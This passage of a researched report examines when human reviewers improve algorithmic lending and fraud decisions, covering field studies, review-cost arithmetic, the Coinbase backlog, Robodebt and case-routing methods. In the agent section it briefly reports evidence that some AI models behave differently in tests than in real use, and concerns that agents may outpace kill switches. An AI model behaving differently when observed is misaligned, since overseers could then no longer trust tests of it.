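Costello and colleagues inferred the slider movements from the amounts lent because the platform did not save them. The gap between recommended and actual lending grew by about 18 percentage points more among lenders with the slider than among the others. Their total lending did not change noticeably, so they were mostly shifting credit from some customers to others.

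Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more among the slider group's customers than among the control group's, and fewer of their debts went to collection agencies. The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts. The slider made no measurable difference with public companies or with private ones that used Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. Costello and colleagues conclude that the model could already use most public information, so people had an advantage only with customers who were hard to observe. Lenders' recorded comments suggest what they knew about customers, such as one customer's promise to pay eventually because the supplier had been generous with its payment terms from the start.

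Discretion made payment worse among customers with many competing suppliers. Lenders may have accepted this risk to win business, since orders grew 68% more in the slider group than in the control group. But the order figures cover each lender's whole business, so the extra orders may not have come from these customers. The model predicted only payment, while a supplier may reasonably accept some late payments in return for more sales.

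The experiment's main weakness is that it lasted only two months, which is long enough to see a customer pay late but not to see how a changed lending policy works out. Costello and colleagues also did not publish in advance which groups of customers they would compare, although an automated search for the groups with the largest changes in lending found similar ones. Costello sat on the platform's advisory board.

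The data did not show refusals, so one check counted customers who disappeared from a lender's records as refused, and the results were slightly stronger. This check helps estimate how many customers lenders refused, but not whether those customers would have paid. That missing information matters less here than in a study of new applicants, because lenders were mostly adjusting limits for existing customers.

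More recent evidence comes from LendingClub, an American platform on which investors funded personal loans. It picked some borrowers at random for verification, which allowed a person to review the algorithm's decision. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) compared verified and unverified borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles. The verified borrowers paid higher interest rates, and the reviewers' adjustments helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's predictions.

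A higher rate can itself push a borrower into default, so Woo and colleagues used a 2016 disruption to the platform's funding to separate the risk reviewers had detected from the risk their rate increases had created. They concluded that the reviewers had mostly detected risk. They also think some of the increases may have been merely cautious, which would mean that some reliable borrowers paid more than their risk justified. Because only people who receive a loan can default on it, the default results cannot show whether reviewers wrongly turned anyone away.

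### Officers who could overrule the software

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a lender in Zhejiang, China. Loan officers made its lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and software alone made them from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought people back. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the software could no longer make up for high risk by charging more. Competition had also pushed the company towards a broader range of small businesses, for which soft information was likely to matter more.

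Under the combined system, software analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to approve the loan, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who talks online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application. The officer makes the final decision and has to write down the reasons.

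Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers often overrode the software, which had recommended refusing about 61% of these loans. On average, they also lent more than it recommended (about 162,000 yuan rather than 127,000), at a lower interest rate and for eight months longer.

The officers' decisions earned an average profit of 13,153 yuan per loan. Chen and colleagues estimate that the software's recommendations would have earned 12,109 yuan, about 8% less. But officers reduced profit on about 43% of the loans, sometimes by a large amount.

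Much of the officers' advantage came from lending more. Dividing average profit by the average credit limit gives about 8.1% for the officers and 9.5% for the software. This comparison is rough, because borrowers do not always use their whole limit, but it suggests that the officers earned more in total but less per yuan of credit. The profit figures leave out the officers' salaries, which the extra 1,044 yuan per loan would have to cover.

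The software's profit is estimated under several assumptions. Where the software would have refused a loan, Chen and colleagues assume that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate. They also assume that defaults would have been the same under either decision, so the estimate leaves out any losses the software would have avoided by refusing people who later defaulted. This probably matters less than it would elsewhere, because the company rarely loses the money it lends. It pursues debtors hard, sometimes by contacting their relatives and business associates. The results on when officers help or harm also held up among loans with a low risk of default.

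Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping data on refused applicants, so the study does not include them. Chen and colleagues argue that this does not affect their comparison. The company told them that officers rarely refuse a loan the software has approved, so the missing applicants are mainly those whom both refused, and there was no disagreement to measure. This argument is reasonable for judging the value of overrides, though it relies on the company's account. The study still cannot identify applicants whom the officer and the software both wrongly refused.

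The most useful results concern when officers helped. Chen and colleagues used the officers' written comments to identify soft information, and the company's records to identify conflicts of interest, fatigue and possible distrust of the software. The table gives their estimates, converted to yuan of profit per 100 yuan lent. Each figure is how much more or less the officers contributed than they did on other loans.

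| Circumstance | Change in officers' contribution (yuan per 100 lent) |
|---|---|
| Comments mention family support for the borrower | +0.46 |
| Comments explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| Comments are unusually long | +0.37 |
| Comments discuss the prospects of the business | +0.22 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 |
| Officer decided during the busiest hours of the day | −0.23 |
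| Officer decided close to a public holiday | −0.38 |
| Officer asked for data the software had already processed | −0.48 |
| Application came through an employee in a remote area | −0.60 |
| Officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same hometown | −1.00 |
| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

The soft information was often ordinary. One officer noted that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another wrote that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation, which was now finished. Like the severance pay in the German case, such details change what a worrying figure means.

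The losses in the table are mostly larger than the gains. Chen and colleagues attribute the last loss to algorithm aversion. They argue that software is better at complicated cases, such as borrowers with several debts, and that officers should change its recommendations less often in those cases. One officer told them that "we have better judgement than the model." But the loss may occur because the software is strongest in these cases, whatever the officers think of it. An officer who asks to see a financial statement again may be making a sensible check. These results are correlations, and when Chen and colleagues analysed all the circumstances together, the results for business prospects and repeated data requests were no longer statistically significant.

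Until July 2024, the company evaluated officers mainly on how many loans they approved. It then began giving equal weight to the default rate. After the change, comments about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains, and hometown ties and remote applications no longer had a significant effect. But the losses that Chen and colleagues link to fatigue and algorithm aversion grew, as did losses among officers who had fallen behind their colleagues. Officers who had more to lose from a bad loan may have worked harder on each case and trusted the software less. The company changed the rules for everyone at once, so other events in the second half of the year may have contributed.

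### Disagreement at the right time

At the Zhejiang lender, officers overruled the software very often. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) studied which kinds of disagreement improve decisions. They ran a field experiment in which human evaluators assessed loan applications with an algorithm. The experiment varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, although the benefit varied across the four conditions.

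Lu explained the results in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an interview in Arizona State University's ASU News. The article's introduction describes loan officers who were "encouraged to critically evaluate" recommendations. According to Lu, the researchers varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind the recommendation. When these factors seemed to contradict each other or the facts of the case, evaluators were more likely to disagree with the recommendation, and their disagreements were more likely to improve the decision.

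A bank could see such a contradiction in the severance case if the software recommended refusing the man because he had no income, but also listed a large recent payment from his employer in his favour. The reviewer could notice that something was wrong with this recommendation without distrusting the software in general.

Showing evaluators the rationale helped them choose better cases in which to disagree with the algorithm, but did not make them disagree much more often. Because the algorithm was already very accurate, most of the gain came from correcting a small number of errors. Too much disagreement made decisions worse, consistent with the earlier arithmetic. Wang and colleagues also found that evaluators disagreed more when their way of deciding differed from the algorithm's, but this difference did not improve the results.

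Lu said that the collaboration reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing bad approvals. This would be an important benefit, because lenders can't normally see wrongful refusals. But counting them requires knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid, and Lu did not explain in the interview how the team knew this. He also did not say how large the improvement was, so a lender could not use his account to judge whether the gain would pay for the evaluators' time.

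In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang report a related field experiment at a major Asian microloan company. Evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and explanations from the software. The combination also reduced gender bias. Lu and Zhang believe it made evaluators rethink their first impressions and notice connections in the data they had overlooked.

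### Advice that customers are more willing to follow

A human reviewer may also affect what customers do, even if the reviewer doesn't improve the decision. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects at one of Germany's largest savings banks. The researchers tested investment advice for a new product the bank was considering, which would let customers invest in other people's personal loans.

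In September 2021, 27 bankers each assessed ten past loans, before and after seeing a neural network's estimate of the risk. In 73% of test cases, the network had correctly predicted whether the borrower would default. The bankers saw the same seven facts about each loan as the network, including the amount, the interest rate and the borrower's income, and could not talk to the borrower. They had the final say, and their recommendations agreed with the network's 70% of the time. On average, their recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the network's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only 27 bankers, the test could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

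The researchers then tested the advice on 130 customers at two branches. Each customer decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, received advice and decided again. The researchers paid some customers, chosen by lottery, according to one of their decisions. They told one group that the advice came from AI and a second group that it came from a banker working with AI. A third group received the same advice as the second but was told only about the banker.

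Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow advice from a banker working with AI than advice from AI alone. For four of the loans, the advice was identical, and customers followed it 79% of the time when a banker was involved and 68% when one was not. Customers who knew only about the banker followed the advice about as often as those who knew about both, so a belief that two advisers are better than one probably doesn't explain the difference. After a further online experiment with 100 people, Yang and colleagues concluded that a banker's involvement mainly increased emotional trust.

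Trusting the advice paid off in this case. The advice was right about seven of the ten loans, with or without the bankers' involvement, and the researchers estimate that payoffs were about 45% higher in the group that heard about both the banker and the AI than in the AI group. That estimate comes from an analysis of the logarithm of payoffs, which gives great weight to investments where a customer lost nearly everything, so it does not mean that customers took home 45% more money on average.

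The past loans had known outcomes, so the researchers could work out what each investment would have earned even if a customer turned it down. However, the study included only loans that the lending platform had already accepted. The bankers' advice was also less realistic than it seemed. Customers heard that it came from one banker, but for each loan they received the bankers' most common recommendation, which smooths out individual mistakes.

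Yang and colleagues warn that the same trust could harm customers if the software were unreliable. A bank could make recommendations more persuasive by putting a banker's name on them, even if nobody had examined them. Customers would be more willing to follow the advice but no better protected from its errors. Higher customer acceptance is therefore poor evidence that a bank's reviewers are catching mistakes.

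### When people improved the decisions

| Study | Comparison | Effect on decisions | Refused applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | Underwriters or software | Software's loans 10% more profitable | Random assignment, but outcomes unknown |
| Liu | Officers or a model | Model's calculated profit at least 38% higher | Studies loan size |
| Costello and colleagues | More or less freedom to adjust a recommendation | Fewer late payments, mainly among obscure companies | Mostly existing customers; refusals inferred |
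| Woo and colleagues | Algorithm with or without human review | Reviewers' changes helped predict default | Default known only for funded loans |
| Chen and colleagues | Officers' decisions or software's recommendations | Officers' profit about 9% higher | No data; assumes both sides agreed |
| Wang and colleagues | Evaluators, algorithm or both | Both together did best | Needs outcomes for refused applicants |
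| Yang and colleagues | AI advice with or without bankers | No significant change in accuracy | Uses past loans with known outcomes |

The percentages in the table can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things, and the software ranges from a system introduced in 2013 to one still in use in 2024. The pattern of successes and failures is more informative.

People mostly improved on software when they had information it lacked. The Zhejiang officers could ask about a lawsuit, and the trade creditors knew customers who had little public presence. The German bankers had no extra information and did not improve the advice. The LendingClub reviewers are a partial exception, since Woo and colleagues believe the reviewers had the same information as the algorithm and interpreted it differently. But verification can also reveal new information, such as whether a stated income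 is real.

Extra knowledge does not help if the reviewer has a reason to misuse it. Of the conflicts of interest that Chen and colleagues measured, hometown ties between officer and borrower were associated with the largest loss, even though an officer from the borrower's hometown might be expected to know more about the borrower. The American underwriters also did worst where a risky loan could help them win a bid. A lender that gives reviewers more discretion without changing what it rewards may therefore lose money.

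People's advantage from soft information may also shrink over time. Chen and colleagues used a language model to sort thousands of officers' comments by topic, and a lender could feed the same comments into its lending software. Liu's combined model already captured some of what skilled officers had learned. People may keep their advantage in obtaining the information longer than their advantage in weighing it. At the Zhejiang lender, obtaining it took about half an hour per applicant.

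## Why thousands of evaluations cannot all be checked by hand

The Zhejiang loan officers who improved on the software's recommendations spent about half an hour talking with each applicant. The illustrative lender has ten reviewers for 10,000 evaluations a day, so they have far less time for each case. A proper check involves opening the file, comparing the form with the supporting documents and deciding whether the recommendation makes sense. If that takes six minutes, checking all 10,000 cases would take 1,000 hours a day. With each reviewer working six hours a day, the lender would need about 167 reviewers.

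### What ten reviewers can check

If the ten reviewers divide their combined 60 hours a day equally among all 10,000 cases, each case gets 21.6 seconds. If they spend six minutes on each case, they can examine 600, and nobody looks at the other 9,400.

If the lender picks the 600 cases at random, about six of them will be wrong. Reviewers who detect 70% of errors will catch about four. The other 96 of the day's 100 errors will be missed, nearly all in files that no reviewer opened.

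Careful review of 600 cases catches only about 4% of the day's errors, so skimming all 10,000 files would be better if reviewers could spot more than 4% of the errors at 21.6 seconds per file. They might manage that with obvious mistakes, such as an income with an extra zero, but they will not discover a severance agreement. Skimming also raises false alarms. If reviewers flag just 2% of the correct evaluations, checking those 198 files properly would take about 20 of their 60 hours. Choosing cases by risk can improve on both random selection and skimming, but it still leaves most files unread.

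### When a review is worth its cost

The lender could hire more people to check every evaluation. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, a six-minute review costs $6, and checking all 10,000 evaluations costs $60,000 a day. At a 70% detection rate, reviewers would catch 70 of the 100 errors, at about $857 each. The expense makes sense only if the average error would have cost more than $857.

The same reasoning works for a single case. A review pays for itself when:

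error rate × detection rate × loss avoided > cost of a review

The left side is the average benefit of one review. For the lender, 0.01 × 0.7 × loss avoided must exceed $6, so the loss avoided must exceed about $857. To catch one error, reviewers must examine about 143 cases, which takes more than 14 hours.

This calculation assumes that reviewers never change a correct evaluation. If they sometimes do, the lender has to add that cost to the right side:

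cost of a review + (1 − error rate) × share of correct evaluations wrongly changed × loss from each wrong change

Suppose reviewers wrongly change 1% of the correct evaluations they see, and each mistake costs $500. This adds an average of $4.95 to the cost of each review and raises the break-even loss from $857 to about $1,564. Among 600 randomly chosen cases, the reviewers would correct about four evaluations and introduce errors into about six. Review could still save money if the errors they correct cost much more than the ones they introduce. But to reduce the number of errors, they would have to wrongly change less than about 0.7% of the correct evaluations.

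The table applies the simpler version of the rule, without wrong changes, to a few invented situations.

| Illustrative situation | Error rate | Detection rate | Cost of a review | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's average case | 1% | 70% | $6 | $857 |
| The same case, reviewed in half the time | 1% | 30% | $3 | $1,000 |
| The same case, with better software | 0.1% | 70% | $6 | $8,571 |
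| A complex business loan | 5% | 70% | $120 | $3,429 |

Halving the review time does not help here because the detection rate falls by more than half. As better software makes errors rarer, each review becomes harder to justify, even if reviewers stay just as alert.

The answer also depends on whose losses the lender counts. Refusing a sound applicant for a small loan may cost the lender $150 in profit, well below the break-even point, but the applicant may lose a car or a job as a result. A lender that counts only its own losses will review too few refusals.

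### Real alert volumes

Some of the best figures on workload come from anti-money-laundering departments. Staff there dismiss software alerts that look like false alarms and turn the rest into cases. Someone then decides whether to send a suspicious activity report to the authorities.

In the United States, about 12,000 institutions filed 2.75 million suspicious activity reports in 2019, according to *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020), a notice from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN estimated that institutions reviewed about 5.56 million new cases and closed 3.2 million of them without a report. Each review took an estimated 20 minutes, and writing down the reasons for closing a case took another 25, for a total of more than three million hours of work.

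The number of cases is uncertain. FinCEN surveyed 13 banks, which filed reports on an average of 42% of their cases, and assumed the same percentage for casinos, money transfer firms and all other institutions. It also had no data on the earlier stage, when staff sort through the raw alerts. The steps it could estimate add up to about two hours of work per report. A bank survey cited in SIFMA's *Joint Trades to FinCEN*, a summary of a letter from financial trade associations, put the figure at 21.41 hours. The associations have a reason to favour a high number because they want lighter reporting requirements, but FinCEN's figure is too low for the whole process because it omits the sorting.

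Most raw alerts may be false alarms. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) cites an average false-alarm rate of 95%, and adds that banks review thousands of alerts every week while most suspicious activity goes undetected. The rate varies widely between systems. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), which describes software for finding accounts that criminals use to move money, 61% of alerts from the old rules were useful. The new software raised that share to more than 89% during a month of live use with three analysts.

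When 95% of alerts are false alarms, an analyst faces the reverse of the lender's problem, since most of the lender's evaluations are right. An analyst who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 95% of the time but would never find a criminal. At 20 minutes per alert, finding one real case takes nearly seven hours on average, even if the analyst never misses one.

Software can make such a workload manageable by raising fewer alerts. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) compares fixed rules with a machine-learning model, assuming 20 minutes per alert and six working hours per analyst. At one hypothetical volume of payments, the rules would produce about 533,000 alerts a day, enough work for nearly 30,000 analysts. The model would produce about 255, enough for 12 to 14. But the model raises only the few alerts most likely to be laundering, so much of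 the laundering would never reach an analyst. The rules would not solve this either, because analysts could check only a few of the 533,000 alerts, chosen more or less arbitrarily.

### How backlogs shorten reviews

A team can fall behind even if its workload is only slightly too large. Suppose the illustrative lender sends its reviewers 700 cases a day when they have time for 600. After 20 working days, 2,000 cases are waiting. To clear this backlog over the next ten working days while new cases keep arriving, the reviewers must finish 900 a day, which leaves four minutes for each case instead of six. As the queue shrinks, the manager may not notice that the detection rate is falling.

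Hiring people quickly can cause the same problem. *In the Matter of Coinbase, Inc* (2023), a settlement between the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) and the cryptocurrency platform, describes a backlog of money-laundering alerts. Coinbase's monthly transactions in November 2021 were 25 times their level in January 2020. By late 2021, more than 100,000 alerts were waiting for review, many of them for months. The company hired over 1,000 contractors to "burn through" the backlog, and in April 2022 it told the regulator that it had solved the problem.

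But Coinbase had not been able to train so many people properly, and at first had no system for auditing the contractors' quality control. An audit firm later sampled the work of three contractors that had together cleared about 73,000 alerts. More than half of the sampled alerts failed the quality check. At one contractor, 96% of 186 sampled alerts of a particular kind failed. Coinbase decided to review about 52,000 alerts again.

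These failure rates do not describe all the contractors, because Coinbase chose the three after its own checks had found problems. An alert can also fail a quality check without involving a crime. But the regulator found possible money laundering and drug trafficking that Coinbase initially missed because of the backlog. The company filed some suspicious activity reports more than six months after it learned of the activity, although the deadline is 30 days after detection. It paid a $50 million penalty and agreed to spend another $50 million on compliance.

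### When checking takes longer than doing the work

Generative AI can create a lot of checking work even when there are few cases. Patrick Hall gave American Banker a hypothetical example in which an AI agent prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person then spends 11 hours verifying them. Hall said the bank would then be taking longer, and probably spending more, than if a person had done the whole job. The work of checking a machine's output is often called the *verification burden*.

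Hall's numbers are invented, and many drafts will be much quicker to check. But software saves labour only if drafting, checking and correcting together take less time than doing the task by hand. A reviewer has to trace the figures in a drafted credit proposal back to their sources, which someone who wrote the proposal would already know. If a tool extracts data with 80% accuracy, like the one at the medium-sized bank described earlier, a draft with 50 figures will contain about ten errors. The reviewer has to check all 50 because there is no way to know in advance which are wrong.

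Companies have reasons to leave verification time out of their reports. According to Hall, a company can easily announce that an agent finished a job in three minutes and not mention the hours people spent checking it. He also expects companies to remove reviewers eventually, because agents and people together cost more than agents alone.

Removing some reviewers can be the right decision under the break-even rule. However, a bank sees lower wage costs within a month, while any resulting losses take longer to become clear. By then, it may have lost the people who knew how to check the work.

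### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's government removed most manual checking from a system, later known as Robodebt, that recovered overpaid welfare benefits. The system did not use AI. The official inquiry, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described it as a set of business rules that could not depart from defined actions.

The department had faced a problem much like the illustrative lender's. Writing on behalf of Australia's ombudsman, Glenn (2017) explained in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that the department found about 300,000 discrepancies a year when it compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had declared. Staff could investigate only the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. An officer would read the file and contact the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, require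 the employer to supply detailed pay records.

The automated version was supposed to carry out about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17. To make this possible, the department stopped asking employers for records and required recipients to explain discrepancies online. If a recipient did not reply or gave incomplete information, the software took the income an employer had reported and spread it evenly over the period of employment, often a whole year.

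This calculation could easily go wrong. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. If the software spread the earnings over the whole year, it would record A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including the fortnights when the person earned nothing. It could then treat correctly paid benefits as a debt.

*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a legal blog's long extract from the inquiry's report, reports that the department began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016. Its officers had previously reviewed that many files in a year. Although only about 40% of people had made contact during its pilots, the department left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters to push people online. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online system, had debts based on averaged income.

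The averaging gave inaccurate results and was unlawful, according to a summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The government stopped relying on it alone in November 2019 and later cancelled the debts. In 2015, the government had expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, with most of the savings coming from this scheme. By June 2026, when a court approved Australia's largest class action settlement, the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

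Much of the damage came from losing the information that officers used to collect. Glenn found that the system could calculate a debt accurately if it had the recipient's complete income details. He also rejected a popular claim that the system had a 20% error rate. In 20% of cases, the department raised no debt after contacting the recipient, and this share had been similar under the manual process. The remaining debts could still be wrong, because many of them were based on averages.

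The work of checking did not disappear either. Recipients had to look for payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The extra checks were also likely to recover less money per case. The inquiry concluded that the 20,000 files officers reviewed each year had probably already yielded most of the overpayments.

Putting people back in the process would not have been enough by itself, because officers who have to follow a bad rule will produce the same bad debts as the software, only more slowly. During an interim phase that began in July 2015, staff applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. They also relied on the tax data when recipients did not respond.

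### Approving every action of an AI agent

AI agents make the capacity problem worse because they carry out sequences of actions. If an agent took 20 steps to process each of the illustrative lender's 10,000 applications, the ten reviewers would have about one second to approve each step.

Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in the speech *Agents of change* that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic." Her examples included agents that trade in markets and agents that shop and pay on a customer's behalf. An agent that refills the fridge would save customers little effort if they had to approve every purchase. She said that financial regulation did not anticipate autonomous agents and may need more sophisticated ways of assigning responsibility.

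Breeden was talking mostly about the near future. She said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk tasks such as research, and that people completed most purchases that agents recommended. The possible safeguards she mentioned included circuit breakers and kill switches that could limit or stop trading across a whole market.

In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members from banks, technology companies and universities warned that AI agents may act too fast for existing kill switches to stop them. Some also worried that switching off one system could block payments elsewhere. One member thought firms might have to monitor the parts of a system in real time because errors in its output would become hard to detect.

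At the June meeting, consortium members again said that human approval may not be practical everywhere and suggested more testing, including simulated crises, according to the Bank of England's record. Testing does not require a reviewer to spend time on every case, but Breeden pointed to evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. Many members also work for companies that would save money if fewer actions needed approval. Reviewers still cannot check thousands of evaluations by hand, but these concerns are a reason to ask which approvals a firm wants to drop.

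### Where full review still makes sense

A person can check every case when there are few cases and mistakes are expensive. Suppose the lender in the example also receives 20 complex business loan applications a day, and each takes two hours to review. Seven reviewers can handle those 40 hours of work. One bad $500,000 loan could cost many times the break-even loss of $3,429 in the table.

Officers at the Zhejiang lender each approved about three loans per working day in 2024, few enough for them to learn things the software did not know. Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank in Connecticut, told American Banker that he wants accountable people to stay involved in risk and credit decisions in particular, because people still know more about what is going on in those areas.

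There are also few rules, even when millions of decisions follow from them, and mistakes in them can do serious harm. Analysts at the large international bank described earlier can therefore approve every new fraud rule, although they could never check every payment. Income averaging was such a rule. Australian government lawyers reviewed it in late 2014 and warned that it might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later did not mention averaging and said that the department would assess income the same way as before.

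## Choosing which cases a person reviews

The illustrative lender's ten reviewers can examine 600 of its 10,000 daily evaluations, so the number of errors they catch depends heavily on which 600 they see. Good routing includes as many of the day's 100 errors as possible in those 600.

To choose which cases a person reviews, the lender first estimates how likely each evaluation is to be wrong. Many models produce a probability of repayment, which helps with this. A recommendation is much more likely to be wrong when the model gives the applicant a 55% chance of repaying than when it gives 97%. The figure is only a rough guide, though, because it describes the chance of repayment, and a careful person might judge the case differently based on information that wasn't in the model's data.

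The lender also estimates how much harm an error would do. Suppose the software has a 20% chance of being wrong about a small loan, where a mistake would cost $500, and a 2% chance of being wrong about a large loan, where a mistake would cost $20,000. The expected loss is $100 for the small loan and $400 for the large one, so a reviewer should see the large loan first, even though the software is more likely to be right about it.

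The lender then sets a threshold for expected loss. A person reviews the cases above it, and the software decides the rest. The lender adjusts the threshold as results come in. If reviewers rarely find errors in cases just above it, the lender can raise it. To find out whether the threshold should be lower, someone has to review a few cases below it. Card-fraud systems routinely select some transactions at random for this purpose, according to *FAA Framework* (2025).

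### What better selection gains

Suppose the lender's routing works fairly well, so the 600 cases it selects contain 40 of the 100 errors. Reviewers still detect 70% of the errors they see, and a review still costs $6.

| Illustrative result for one day | 600 random cases | 600 routed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 600 | 6 | 40 |
| Errors caught | about 4 | 28 |
| Errors seen but missed | about 2 | 12 |
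| Errors nobody sees | 94 | 60 |
| Review cost per error caught | $857 | $129 |

With routing, the same people working the same hours catch almost seven times as many errors. If they wrongly change 1% of the correct evaluations they see, they correct 28 errors and introduce about six. With random selection, they introduced more errors than they corrected.

The detection rate may not stay at 70%. Errors are more common among the routed cases, at nearly 7%, which should make reviewers more willing to flag them. But these cases may be harder to judge, because software predictions tend to be less certain for the same borderline applications that people disagree about.

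Even with good routing, 72 of the 100 errors remain. Of these, 60 never reach a person, so training the reviewers better can reduce only the other 12.

### Fixed limits

The simplest routing rules use a fixed limit. A lender might send every loan above $50,000 to a reviewer, or every application from a new customer. Staff can easily understand such a rule, and the lender can predict the workload. The rule also works when the software's probabilities are poor, or when there are none, as with the German banks' traffic lights.

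A rule can also cover a whole type of decision. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose rating each use of AI by its risk and choosing the form of oversight based on that rating. They suggest keeping a person in the loop where real-time judgment can prevent harm, and having people intervene periodically in uses such as fraud detection. A bank can use this method to decide where it needs reviewers, but not to choose which individual payments they should review.

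A limit on loan size is a weak way to choose cases because size measures the possible harm, not the chance of an error. Reviewers may spend the day on large, straightforward loans while small, doubtful ones go through unreviewed. A person would review the application from the couple with the severance pay only if they asked for a large enough loan. A rule that selects applicants close to retirement would catch their case, but only if someone at the bank had thought to add it.

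### Chow's rule

Some software can decline to decide and pass the case on. Computer scientists call this a *reject option*, although the software rejects the decision and not the applicant. The standard way to use it is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who set out the best possible trade-off between errors and referrals in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). In simple form, a case should go to a person when:

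chance that the automatic decision is wrong × loss if it is wrong > cost of review

This is the earlier break-even rule applied to one case at a time. It leaves out the detection rate because it assumes that a review always reaches the correct decision at a fixed cost.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a review costs 0.2 times as much as an error. The software outputs yes when the probability of "yes" is above 80% and no when it is below 20%. A person reviews the cases in between. The rule doesn't require an exact probability, since 88% and 96% both result in a yes.

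At the illustrative lender, a review costs $6. If an error costs $1,500, the software should decide alone only when its chance of being wrong is below 0.4%. The average chance is 1%, so many more than 600 cases could qualify for review. With only ten reviewers, the lender has to raise the threshold until about 600 cases remain. If the software has a 3% chance of being wrong on the least risky of these, reviewing that case still prevents about $32 in losses on average at a 70% detection rate, so the lender would save money by hiring another reviewer.

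*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) separates two reasons for passing a case to a person. A case is *ambiguous* when similar past applicants had different outcomes, and *novel* when there were hardly any similar applicants. Chow's rule handles ambiguous cases well because their probabilities will be close to 50%. Novel cases are more dangerous because a model can produce a probability of 98% for an applicant unlike any in its data, so a lender needs a separate test for novelty.

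### Learning to defer

Chow's rule concerns the software's weaknesses but not the reviewer's. A case that is hard for the software may be just as hard for a person, and then the review adds cost without improving the decision. *Learning to defer* addresses this by also estimating how well the reviewer would do. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) draws the same distinction: methods that learn only when to reject have no access to the expert who will receive the case. The rule becomes:

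chance that the software is wrong × loss > cost of review + chance that the result is still wrong after review × loss

Suppose the software has a 5% chance of misjudging an application, and an error in either direction costs $2,000. The expected cost of letting the software decide is $100. If reviewers catch 70% of errors in cases like this and wrongly change 1% of correct evaluations, about 2.5% of results are still wrong. The expected cost, including the cost of the review itself, is then about $55, so a person should review the case. But if reviewers catch only 30% of errors and wrongly change 5% of correct evaluations, the chance of a wrong result rises to about 8% and the total expected cost to $171, so the software should decide alone.

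Officers at the Zhejiang lender added more value when they could explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow, and did worse with borrowers who owed money to several lenders. Chow's rule might send all these cases to an officer, while a model that learns to defer might let the software decide on borrowers with several debts.

Such differences also matter in fraud work. *PixSim* (2026), a simulation of fraud in instant payments, assumes that analysts stop 85% of payments by criminals who have taken over an account, but only 55% of those in which the criminal tricks the account holder into paying. An account takeover leaves traces such as an unfamiliar device, whereas a deceived customer authorises the payment themselves. If these figures are roughly right, an analyst's time is better spent on a possible account takeover than on an equally likely scam of the same size.

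Sending more cases to people can make some results worse. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models analysts who check security alerts and correctly identify about 90% of real attacks. When they reviewed every alert instead of about one in eight, false alarms fell from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the share of attacks detected also fell, from 97% to 89%, because the analysts dismissed some real ones.

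Learning to defer is difficult mainly because a lender needs data on how its reviewers perform on different kinds of cases, and usually only one reviewer sees each case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) presents a method that needs only one past judgment per case and keeps each analyst's workload within a set limit. In fraud detection tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. The authors worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software.

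Researchers often use simulated reviewers to test methods of choosing cases because large collections of real reviewers' decisions are hard to get. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for testing these methods on fraud alerts, contains the decisions of 50 simulated analysts with different skills and biases. A method may perform better in tests with simulated analysts than with real people, whose mistakes follow less regular patterns.

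### Tests on credit and fraud data

In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) compared methods for choosing which cases go to a person, using 15 public datasets that included credit defaults and card fraud. They used *conformal prediction*, in which software gives a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. For a loan, the set might contain "will repay", "will default", both or neither. If the set contains exactly one answer, the software acts on it. A person reviews the case if the set contains both answers, which means the case is ambiguous, or neither, which means it is unusual.

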